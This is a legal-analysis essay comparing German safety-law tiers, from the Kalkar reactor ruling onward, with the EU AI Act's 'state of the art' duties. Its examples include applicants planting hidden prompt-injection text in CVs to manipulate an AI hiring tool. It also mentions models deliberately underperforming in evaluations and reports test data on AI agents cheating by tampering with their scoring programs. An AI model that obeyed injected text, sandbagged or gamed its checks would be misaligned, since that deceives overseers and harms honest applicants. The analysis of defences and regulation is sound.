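# "State of the art" as a legal safety standard for AI developers

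## What are Germany's three tiers of technical safety, and what did the Kalkar decision say about them?

A law regulating a dangerous technology can specify the safety measures, such as the thickness of a boiler wall, or it can require operators to keep to the "state of the art" and leave officials, courts and engineers to work out what that means at a given time. Lawmakers tend to prefer the second approach when a technology changes faster than they can amend statutes. The European Union chose it for its AI Act, which uses the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art".

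German safety law contains three versions of this kind of wording, each stricter than the one before:

- *Generally recognised rules of technology* are methods that have proved themselves in practice and that most practitioners accept.
- *Stand der Technik* covers advanced methods whose practical suitability is assured, even if most of the trade does not use them yet.
- The *state of science and technology* is whatever the latest established scientific knowledge shows to be necessary.

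Translators usually render *Stand der Technik* as "state of the art", so a reader of an English text cannot always tell how strict a standard the drafters intended. The leading authority on the differences between the three tiers is the German Federal Constitutional Court's 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor, *Kalkar Case 1*.

### The farmer and the reactor

The SNR-300 was a prototype fast breeder, a reactor that turns uranium into plutonium and can produce more fuel than it burns. On 18 December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial permit to build it at Kalkar, a town near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked and lost in the local administrative court.

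Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology made necessary. On appeal, the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament had to set a more concrete standard for a technology that runs on plutonium. The judges saw a breach of the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, according to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), a summary of their order. They could not set aside an act of parliament themselves, so they referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

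The Constitutional Court unanimously upheld section 7. It agreed with the appeal judges that the choice for or against nuclear energy affects citizens so deeply that parliament has to make it. But parliament had already made that choice in the Atomic Energy Act, which covered breeder reactors. If unforeseen developments later undermined the choice, the constitution might require parliament to reconsider it. For the technical requirements for a safe reactor, however, the court considered open wording better than precise wording.

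The court's reason was the right to life and health, which the German constitution obliges the state to protect. The Atomic Energy Act dates from 1959. If parliament had filled it with fixed technical rules, operators would only have had to meet standards based on what engineers knew that year. An open term becomes more demanding as knowledge grows, without any amendment. The court called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and considered rigid rules a step backwards for safety. It accepted that open wording makes the law less certain, and expected regulations, official practice and case law to reduce the uncertainty over time, as the full translation from Taiwan's Judicial Yuan shows.

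The court left it to the executive to give the open term its content, because a licensing authority can reassess risks and adjust requirements faster than parliament can. If anyone sues, the task passes to the courts. The SNR-300 never went into operation, and the government abandoned it in 1991.

### One factory under three standards

A factory that gives off dust shows how the standards differ. Suppose an authority has to decide what filter the factory needs.

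If the law refers to the generally recognised rules of technology, the authority has to find out what most practitioners consider right. If nearly every plant in the trade has run a fabric filter for twenty years without trouble, the factory needs one too. This is relatively easy to establish, since an official can ask practitioners or look up the trade's published rules. The weakness, as the German Federal Constitutional Court pointed out, is that the standard always lags behind the technology. A better filter does not count until most of the trade has adopted it, and the trade has little reason to hurry while the law requires only what most plants already do.

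A measure can qualify as Stand der Technik even if most of the industry does not use it. Section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act, the German statute on industrial pollution, defines Stand der Technik as the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods at which the practical suitability of a measure appears assured. In his 1981 lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, the jurist Marburger explains that "assured" means trials have shown that the measure works, even if it is not yet established in practice. The authority therefore cannot demand a filter that exists only as a drawing. But if two plants have successfully run a new filter that catches far more of the fine dust, the authority can demand it of the factory, even though ninety-eight competitors still use fabric filters.

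Fact-finding is the harder part, because the authority can no longer just go by what most engineers think. The court noted that the authority has to enter the engineers' dispute and judge for itself what is technically necessary and suitable. For example, the factory's engineers might object that the two plants process different materials, and the filter's manufacturer might reply that this makes no difference. An official who works for neither company then has to decide who is right.

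The state of science and technology widens the range of knowledge the authority has to consider. Marburger explains that this includes research from other disciplines as well as engineering and, in principle, the findings of an outsider as much as the prevailing view. But he says that only established knowledge counts, meaning hypotheses that have survived experimental tests, because a standard that admitted every untested theory would let in more error than the two milder standards and might be less safe.

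The standards also differ in what the authority may demand, which is probably the most important difference. Suppose medical research has established that particles too fine for any existing filter cause disease. Under Stand der Technik, the factory installs the best filter with assured suitability and keeps operating. Under the state of science and technology, it has to stop those particles, and if nobody can yet build a filter that does so, it gets no licence. The court said expressly that current technical feasibility does not limit the precautions an applicant for a reactor licence must take. This passage is in the Judicial Yuan translation, but Donald Kommers's abridged English translation omits it and shortens the standard to "existing scientific knowledge", so English readers can easily miss how far the standard goes.

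This standard is the most demanding for officials, who must take a position on open scientific controversies when expert reports conflict. German law reserves it for a few fields, above all nuclear energy. A factory with a dust problem, for example, must meet the Stand der Technik instead.

### Where cost comes in

EU law on industrial emissions has a standard similar to Stand der Technik, called "best available techniques". The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 defines these as the most effective and advanced stage in the development of activities and their methods of operation, so far as that stage indicates the practical suitability of particular techniques. The German definition in section 3(6) is similar because Germany rewrote it in 2001 to fit earlier EU rules.

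Under the EU definition, a technique is "available" only if the industrial sector concerned can introduce it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. The main sentence of the German definition does not mention cost, but an annex to the Act requires authorities to consider whether the effort is proportionate to the benefit for installations of a given kind. Both tests therefore depend on the type of plant, not on the owner's finances. A factory can argue that a new filter would cost any plant of its type too much for the amount of dust it would catch, but it cannot use its own bad year as an argument.

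The EU system is more specific about the consequences. For each sector, the European Commission adopts conclusions that include the emission levels the best available techniques achieve, and national authorities must set their limits accordingly. They may grant a plant a laxer limit if its location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the costs disproportionate to the environmental benefit. For plants outside the EU regime, German authorities rely mainly on national technical instructions.

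Section 7 requires that a licence be refused when the necessary precaution does not exist. Neither system has an equivalent rule, and both start from techniques that already work somewhere at an affordable cost.

### The test for residual risk

Even the strictest standard leaves some risk, and the question from section 7 is how much. Traditional German law on public safety starts from "danger", which Huber, in *Risk Decisions in German Constitutional and Administrative Law*, describes as a situation that will damage a protected good with sufficient probability if events take their course. The required probability is lower when the good is more valuable. Huber notes that nobody would have been willing to let state supervision of nuclear plants begin only once an accident had become likely. The law therefore demands precautions well before that point, and needs a rule for where they may end.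 Residual risk is the risk that lawfully remains after the operator has taken the required precautions.

The German Federal Constitutional Court first distinguished residual risk from residual damage. The Atomic Energy Act allows no residual damage, so the authority must refuse a licence if building or running the plant will harm people's lives or health. The Act does allow residual risk, meaning a remaining possibility of damage, because nobody can rule out every future accident with absolute certainty.

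That possibility has to be as small as possible, and the graver the type and consequences of the harm, the smaller it has to be. Engineers often express a similar idea as risk = probability × extent of damage, which is also how Marburger defines technical risk. If the law held this product constant, an accident a thousand times worse would be acceptable at a thousandth of the probability. The court adopted no such formula and named no figure, and said only that the allowed probability must fall as the harm gets graver.

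The court then explained why the law cannot require zero risk. People predict accidents from how often similar things went wrong in the past or, where experience is lacking, from simulations, and new experience can correct either kind of prediction. Such knowledge only ever approximates the truth. Demanding rules that exclude every threat to fundamental rights with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any state approval of technology. Estimates based on practical reason therefore have to suffice.

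Under the resulting standard of practical reason, an authority may license a plant only if such damage appears "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. The court considered uncertainties beyond this threshold inescapable, so all citizens have to bear them as "socially adequate burdens" (*sozialadäquate Lasten*). People living near a reactor are therefore entitled to very strict precautions, but not to have the area free of reactors.

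The pro-nuclear association behind Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018) quotes this passage under a heading which states that Germany may not arbitrarily ban nuclear energy. The passage gives that argument little support. The court was describing the least protection that the constitution requires, and parliament remains free to offer more. In the same judgment the court even accepted that an authority may, in special and unforeseen circumstances, refuse a licence to an applicant who meets every condition in section 7. After the Fukushima accident of 2011 Germany did decide to stop bearing the burden, though slowly. Kersten (2012) asked whether a plan that kept the last reactor running until the end of 2022 was really a farewell to residual nuclear risk. (The last ones closed in April 2023.)

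### Marburger's objection

Taken literally, the court's reasoning makes human knowledge the only limit on precaution and ignores cost. Marburger found it hard to believe that such a rule could count as practical reason. An event that nobody can rule out with certainty is possible, however improbable, and safety engineers know from experience that what can happen eventually will. Any safety standard can also be improved by adding another barrier or backup pump, if money is no object. Because these events and improvements are all within human knowledge, a duty limited only by knowledge would be endless.

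Nuclear lawyers usually replied that cost matters only for precautions below the threshold of danger, and that operators must avert a danger whatever the cost. Marburger agreed about clear dangers but found the threshold hard to place, because danger and acceptable risk differ only in degree. He asked whether danger begins at an accident probability of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ per plant and year. For twenty reactors that each run for forty years, those figures imply a chance of roughly 0.8, 0.08 or 0.008 per cent of at least one accident. Measurement cannot settle which of these counts as practically excluded, so somebody has to make a value judgement.

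Marburger wanted that judgement to include cost. He argued that in the grey zone between risk and danger, the duty to add precautions should end when the probability of damage is sufficiently small and the safety gained from a further measure is out of proportion to its cost, though safety still comes first in cases of doubt. He based this partly on the constitutional principle of proportionality and partly on economics. An industrial society cannot do without technology and has finite resources, he argued, and excessive safety demands on something like the energy supply can endanger the lives they are meant to protect.

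The objection works well against the literal reading, but less clearly against the test itself. The test requires risks to be "practically excluded", not completely excluded, so an authority can stop requiring precautions without considering what the next pump would cost. It might well find a probability of 10⁻⁷ negligible whatever the expense of reducing it. Cost would matter in cases close to the line, and the court gave very little guidance on those.

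### Who decides in the end

Critics also objected to the open terms on democratic grounds. If parliament writes only "state of science and technology" into a law, officials and judges decide how much risk the public must live with, and investors cannot tell in advance what a licence will require. Marburger took this criticism seriously. The jurist Justus Wilhelm Hedemann had warned in 1933 of a "flight into general clauses", and Marburger thought that in safety law this could look like parliament's flight from political responsibility. His worst example was the Chemicals Act of 1980, which refers in one section to the state of scientific "findings", in another to the state of scientific "finding", and elsewhere to "established" scientific knowledge, without explaining the difference.

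He nevertheless agreed with the court on the main point, because detailed statutory rules could never keep up. He proposed tying the open terms to technical standards written by private bodies such as DIN, the German standards institute, and VDE, the association of electrical engineers. The constitution does not let parliament order everyone to follow whatever VDE publishes, because that would give legislative power to a private association. But a statute can require compliance with the recognised rules and presume that anyone who follows the VDE rules complies. A court can still find that the VDE rules fall short of the legal standard, and an operator can choose another method that is equally safe. A German regulation on electrical installations had worked this way since 1937, and EU product law relies on a similar presumption today.

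This arrangement leaves much of the decision to standards committees. Marburger saw that as partly an advantage, because the committees have the expertise and weigh economic interests against safety as they draft. He also conceded that it is often difficult in practice to staff them with competent people and balance the representation of affected interests.

Nuclear plants had few such rules at the time, so much depended on the licensing authorities and the judges who reviewed their decisions. The Constitutional Court had left open how closely judges should review them. One possibility it mentioned was that, where scientific knowledge has gaps, judges should check only whether the authority had stayed within the range that the science allows. The Federal Administrative Court settled the question in its judgment of 19 December 1985 on the planned reactor at Wyhl. As a 2008 court letter summarises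 the result, the law assigns the evaluation of scientific disputes and the resulting risk assessment to the executive, and administrative courts may not substitute their own evaluation. IPPNW, a physicians' organisation opposed to nuclear power, reproduces the letter in a brief against the Biblis power station.

Judges can still check whether the authority drew on all tenable scientific and technical knowledge and did not act arbitrarily, as Kalkar requires. A farmer in the position of the Kalkar claimant can therefore win by showing that the authority overlooked a serious study, but not merely by persuading the judges that the study is right and the authority's experts are wrong.

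The Wyhl judgment also widened the authority's task. The judges held that precaution extends to harm that cannot be ruled out only because science can neither confirm nor deny the causal link. This goes beyond Marburger's view that only established knowledge counts, and it is hard to say in general when a mere suspicion becomes serious enough to require action. The authorities have needed help with such questions. In 2002, the federal environment ministry obtained a two-part report on precautions against accidents beyond those that reactors are designed to withstand. In the first part, the reactor safety company GRS surveyed what plants in Germany and abroad had installed. The second part, by Roller (2002), in *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums*, was a legal opinion on what precautions the state of science and technology required.

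## What does the EU AI Act's "generally acknowledged state of the art" require of high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most others alone, and places its heaviest safety duties on high-risk AI systems. These include parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, and stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring or police work. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which range from training data quality to human oversight. These requirements start to apply only in December 2027, so courts have not yet ruled on how strict they are.

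### What the phrase does in the Act

Under Article 8(1), providers must meet the requirements for high-risk systems while taking into account the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". The phrase therefore affects how the other articles are read but does not create a separate duty. It can make those articles stricter, because a provider cannot plead ignorance of a well-known safeguard, or more lenient, because an authority can hardly demand a safeguard that nobody has shown to work. According to Recital 64, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, the provider's measures should also be proportionate and effective.

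Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control the risks it cannot eliminate and inform users about the system. Under Recital 65, the provider should adopt the most appropriate measures in light of the state of the art in AI.

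The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 does not specify who decides this. In practice the provider makes the first assessment, and it may not put the system on the market if it finds the risk unacceptable, as VDE explains in its guidance. This restriction seems similar to the German rule for reactor licences.

Article 9(3) considerably weakens the resemblance to reactor licensing. It limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. An engineering problem that nobody can solve is a reason to refuse a reactor licence, but under the Act a risk that nobody can reasonably reduce may be excluded from the assessment. If a warning in the instructions counts as mitigation, few risks would be excluded, since a provider can warn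 about almost anything.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must withstand attackers who tamper with the training data or craft inputs that cause mistakes. The article contains no figures, but it requires providers to declare their accuracy levels in the instructions for use and the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Under Recital 74, the "appropriate level" should be "in accordance with" the generally acknowledged state of the art, which is a tighter link to that standard than Article 8 makes.

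### Which German tier it resembles

"Generally acknowledged" sounds like the first tier, the generally recognised rules of technology, but "state of the art" is the usual translation of the second, *Stand der Technik*. The German version of the Act does not settle which tier is meant, because it combines the two in the same way. BIO-PRO's *Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)* (2024), a summary for the health industry, gives the German phrase as *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*. German usage would not bind the EU's courts in any case, since they give a term in EU law one meaning for all languages.

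The choice matters. Suppose a company sells a tool that uses a language model to rank job applications, and some applicants hide white text on the white background of their CVs with instructions to rank them first. Most vendors of such tools strip out invisible text, and two have also successfully run a filter that catches instructions disguised as ordinary sentences.

The first German tier requires the company to strip out invisible text. The second also requires it to add the filter, even though most competitors don't use one. If established research showed that applicants could get past both defences and do serious harm, the third would keep the tool off the market until someone found a better defence.

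### The case for accepted good practice

The strongest evidence for a reading close to the first tier comes from medical device regulation. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation uses the same phrase in its general safety requirements, and manufacturers usually interpret it using ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. ISO 14971 defines the state of the art as the stage of technical capability at a given time, based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note to the definition equates this with generally accepted good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. The note also gives "generally acknowledged state of the art" as a synonym.

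AI in a medical device will often have to satisfy both laws, and it would be odd if the same words meant two things for one product. The Commission also seems to have had this meaning in mind, since its draft request for AI standards defined the term in nearly the same way, according to *The principles for interpreting the requirements for high-risk AI systems* (Caballero Cuevas, 2025). Caballero Cuevas concludes that the phrase covers well-established best practices and excludes research that is still experimental, though the benchmark should rise as the technology advances.

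The medical precedent defines "state of the art" but gives little detail on what it requires. *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025), by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, compares the medical device rules with the AI Act. It finds that the device rules require repeatability, reliability and performance in general terms, and have no counterpart to the AI Act's provisions on accuracy and robustness. A manufacturer that already complies with the device rules therefore still has to check its model's accuracy on test data and train the model to cope with disturbed inputs. The Medical Device Regulation also weighs risks against the benefit to patients, while Article 9 of the AI Act does not.

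A further argument comes from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whose amendments to the Act include a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Providers with adequate safeguards are exempt, and under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. The recital omits "generally acknowledged", and the German text, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), has plain *Stand der Technik*. If the difference is deliberate, high-risk systems face a milder benchmark than image generators do. But recital 65, which concerns high-risk systems, also omits the phrase, so the drafters may simply have been inconsistent.

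### The case for a stricter benchmark

However, the articles use the phrases "as far as technically feasible" and "as resilient as possible", which refer to what engineers can do rather than what they usually do. If the company could easily install the second filter, it would struggle to argue that stripping out invisible text had made its tool as resilient as possible.

A benchmark based on settled practice would also require very little where practice has not settled. The recognised rules for boilers drew on generations of experience, but vendors of language-model hiring tools have only a few years of it, and the attacks change all the time. If authorities waited for most of the trade to agree on a defence, applicants might have stopped using the attack by then. Critics have long complained that the first tier always lags behind the technology, and this problem is more serious for AI than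 for dust filters.

Doing what competent peers do and keeping up with the cutting edge are different requirements whenever the best available safeguard is not yet common, but it is easy to conflate the two readings and tell providers to do both.

The wording probably allows something in between, because specialists can acknowledge a method long before most companies adopt it. They may agree, for example, that vendors should test a hiring tool on applicants unlike those in its training data, even if few vendors do. If the test is acknowledgement by specialists, the second filter's status depends on whether they accept it as sound, not on how many companies have bought it. That would place the Act between the first and second German tiers, with Articles 9 and 15 moving it closer to the second. It does not reach the third, because experimental findings do not count and technical feasibility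 limits what the provider must do.

### How a committee turns the phrase into standards

Most providers will wait for harmonised standards rather than work out from the Act's text what "state of the art" requires. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards at the Commission's request. National standards bodies such as DIN send experts to the committee. The experts try to reach consensus on a draft, and the national bodies then comment and vote on it.

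A finished standard gains special legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's amended request to the standards bodies confirms that such standards can give this presumption for Articles 9 to 15. An authority that doubts the system's compliance has to show what is wrong with it. Providers may choose another method, but they must then demonstrate that it meets the Act. Marburger had recommended much the same arrangement for German safety law.

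For most stand-alone systems, the provider checks its own compliance, whether or not it uses a standard. But under Article 43, providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can go without an outside assessor only if they fully apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.

Article 8 offers no exemption for a provider whose harmonised standard has become outdated. But the presumption of conformity lasts as long as the standard is cited in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A national authority can also act against a particular system while the standard is still cited. Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the possible causes of non-compliance, and Article 82 allows measures even against a system that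 complies with the Act but still presents a risk. These steps take time, and until someone acts, an outdated standard in effect determines the state of the art.

If a standard is late or deals poorly with fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption. Before doing so, it should consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the standard, according to the recital that the legal database Springlex prints with Article 40.

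This gives JTC 21 a lot of influence over what counts as safe enough. Marburger worried about whether standards committees represent everyone with a stake in the result, and the same concern has now arisen in the EU. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the committees work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

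### What a standard can settle about robustness

Lawyers and machine-learning researchers don't always use the same terms in the same way. Researchers use "robustness" both for coping with accidental disturbances and for withstanding deliberate attacks, whereas Article 15 puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compared Article 15 with machine-learning research to bring the legal and technical terms closer together. A standard can set the definitions so that a vendor and an authority at least mean the same thing.

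A standard can also specify how to test a system. For the hiring tool, it could list the kinds of hidden instruction that testers must try, set the number of attempts, and define a successful attack. This would add detail to Article 9(8), which requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with roughly 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of this kind succeed. If another vendor ran the same test, the two results could be compared.

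However, the figure applies only to attacks like the ones on the list. Applicants look for any attack that works and may share it online, and 300 failed attempts with old tricks are little evidence of how the tool will handle a new one. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by designing attacks specifically against them, so a defence that a standard prescribes could soon stop working. A standard that requires vendors to keep looking for new attacks and to repair the tool would stay useful for longer, but an authority would have less to measure.

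Engineers also cannot tell from test results whether 1 per cent is acceptable. A successful attack on a hiring tool pushes an honest applicant down the list, while a mistake in software that reads medical scans might mean a missed tumour. Marburger had the same problem with accident probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, but it is harder here because one law covers such different harms. A standard for all high-risk systems can hardly set a single threshold. More likely, it will require providers to choose and justify their own.

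Standards can make the Act's requirements more specific. According to VDE's guidance, EN 18228, the planned standard on risk management, sets an order of priority: safe design first, then protective measures, and user information last. VDE thinks that Article 9 itself contains no such ranking. That seems too strong, since the article reserves control measures for risks that the provider "cannot" eliminate, but a standard would settle the question.

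### Late standards and the postponement

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so providers faced a risk that they might have to comply with terms like "appropriate" and "acceptable" before any official standards defined them.

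Lawmakers responded with the Digital Omnibus, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It says that late standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June.

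Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses most of the changes as cosmetic and says the EU has only given itself more time. Her main objection is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which more time does not fix. The extra time does help providers who cannot tell what the Act requires, provided the standards are ready before it ends.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July the publication of the first standard written for the Act. It covers quality management, the procedures by which a company organises its compliance, which Article 17 requires. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, so it now carries a presumption of conformity. The other standards were still in development in October, so a vendor does not yet have an official standard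 for how many hidden instructions its tool has to withstand.

### State of the art in EU security law

Providers and their customers also have to deal with other EU security laws. Several of these use similar language, but the laws differ in whether they mention cost.

| Law | Whom it binds | Role of the state of the art | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 32 | Organisations that process personal data | One factor in choosing security appropriate to the risk | Named |
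| NIS2 Directive, Article 21 | Mainly larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud services | One factor, along with relevant European and international standards | Named |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Named for protecting data, for example by encryption | Not named |
| AI Act, Articles 8 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Guide to reading all the requirements | Not named |

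An employer that uses the hiring tool has to protect applicants' data under the GDPR. If the employer is a large hospital or an energy company, it must also secure its networks under NIS2. Under either law, it may argue that a further safeguard costs too much for the risk involved, because both laws list cost as a factor. The AI Act has no such express wording for the vendor, which would have to rely on "proportionate" in recital 64 or "reasonably" in Article 9(3), much as a German factory owner has to look beyond the main definition of Stand der Technik to the annex on proportionality.

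The vendor may also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act if it sells the tool as software, and the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the two laws interact. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product can be treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. To qualify, it must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and its declaration of conformity must show that it reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard for this route came out on 18 November 2026. This route does not cover accuracy or robustness against ordinary errors, which the vendor has to establish separately under the AI Act.

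## What standard applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and would they pass the Kalkar test?

The requirements for high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose, such as hiring or reading medical scans. The large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no single purpose, so the AI Act regulates them in a separate chapter. That chapter's strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations by a computer), and the Commission can designate others. A risk counts as systemic if it comes specifically from these models' advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

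### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must report serious incidents and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

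Article 55 mentions the state of the art only in the duty to test models. It also requires developers to "mitigate" risks, but doesn't specify how effective the mitigation has to be. German law, by contrast, requires a factory owner to install a dust filter that meets the Stand der Technik.

The word "standardised" also fits poorly with "state of the art", because experts need time to agree on a standard test, and by then researchers may have found better ones. Unlike Article 8, Article 55 does not require the state of the art to be "generally acknowledged", which might imply a stricter benchmark. But the Act's wording is too inconsistent elsewhere for this omission to be strong evidence.

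### Two definitions in the Code of Practice

Until harmonised standards exist, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that Article 55 covers, according to the Commission's page about the Code.

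The chapter's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods these providers accept as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

Best practice in this sense resembles the generally recognised rules of technology, since both depend on what practitioners accept. But the Code does not require a method to have been proven over years of use, and there are very few practitioners. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. If there were eight providers, five could make a method best practice by agreeing on it.

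The Code's "state of the art" is clearly stricter than the first German tier and probably stricter than the second, Stand der Technik, because the definition does not require assured practical suitability. The word "forefront" resembles a phrase Marburger quotes for the third tier, which moves the standard "to the front of scientific progress". However, the third tier, the state of science and technology, includes only established knowledge, and a method at the forefront of AI research may be a few weeks old and barely tested. The definition therefore fits best between the second and third tiers, although it could admit methods too uncertain for either.

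"State of the art" therefore has two nearly opposite meanings under one law. For high-risk systems, it may mean only accepted good practice, as it does for medical devices. For the most capable models, the Code defines it as going beyond best practice. That definition is in a glossary that applies only to the chapter, so a court could still interpret Article 55 as requiring less.

### Strict about testing, flexible about safeguards

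Signatories to the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate a model, to work out how it could cause harm, and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They must also draw out the model's full abilities. For example, testers should get as much out of the model as criminals who might misuse it could, and should guard against the model underperforming on purpose. Under the Code, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, and companies must normally use outside evaluators as well as their own.

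Safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which under the glossary can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, depending on what the risk requires. A recital adds that "appropriate" will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Taken literally, that exception would almost never apply, because the Kalkar court considered it beyond human knowledge to prove safety conclusively.

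The security requirement is more concrete. A company has to protect its model against, among others, outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

Under the Code, signatories may also continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and withdraw it if necessary. As written, this rule is close to section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids granting a licence if a required precaution is missing.

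The large difference is that the developer writes the test. It defines capability levels, decides which safeguards each level needs, adds a safety margin and justifies these choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can express its risk estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice", which seems right for the procedure, but the Code sets no common minimum for how safe the model must be.

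### What the AI Office can enforce

By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission instead presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a company that carried out every measure has not complied. A company that does not follow the Code has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

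Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to pursue such arguments. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Office can ask the provider to mitigate it. The Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

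The AI Office will need to know where the forefront is, but the companies it supervises hold much of that knowledge. The problem extends to firms that build products on these models. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools with little human involvement. Providers had to use their own judgement, based partly on what expert groups and the industry itself published about the state of the art.

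### An illustration with agents that cheat

Test results for agents show how much the choice of tier could matter. The safety-testing company Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and counted how often the agents cheated on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scored them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hypothetical middling developer might have an agent that cheats in 18 per cent of runs. Under the generally recognised rules of technology, it would have to do what most developers do, perhaps test for cheating and correct the worst cases, and could then release the agent at 18 per cent. Under Stand der Technik, it would have to adopt the methods that keep the best agents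 at 1 to 4 per cent, provided that trials had shown them to work. Under the state of science and technology, even 0.8 per cent might be too much. If the agent ran equipment where one act of cheating could kill people, the developer would have to keep it off the market until somebody found a way to prevent that.

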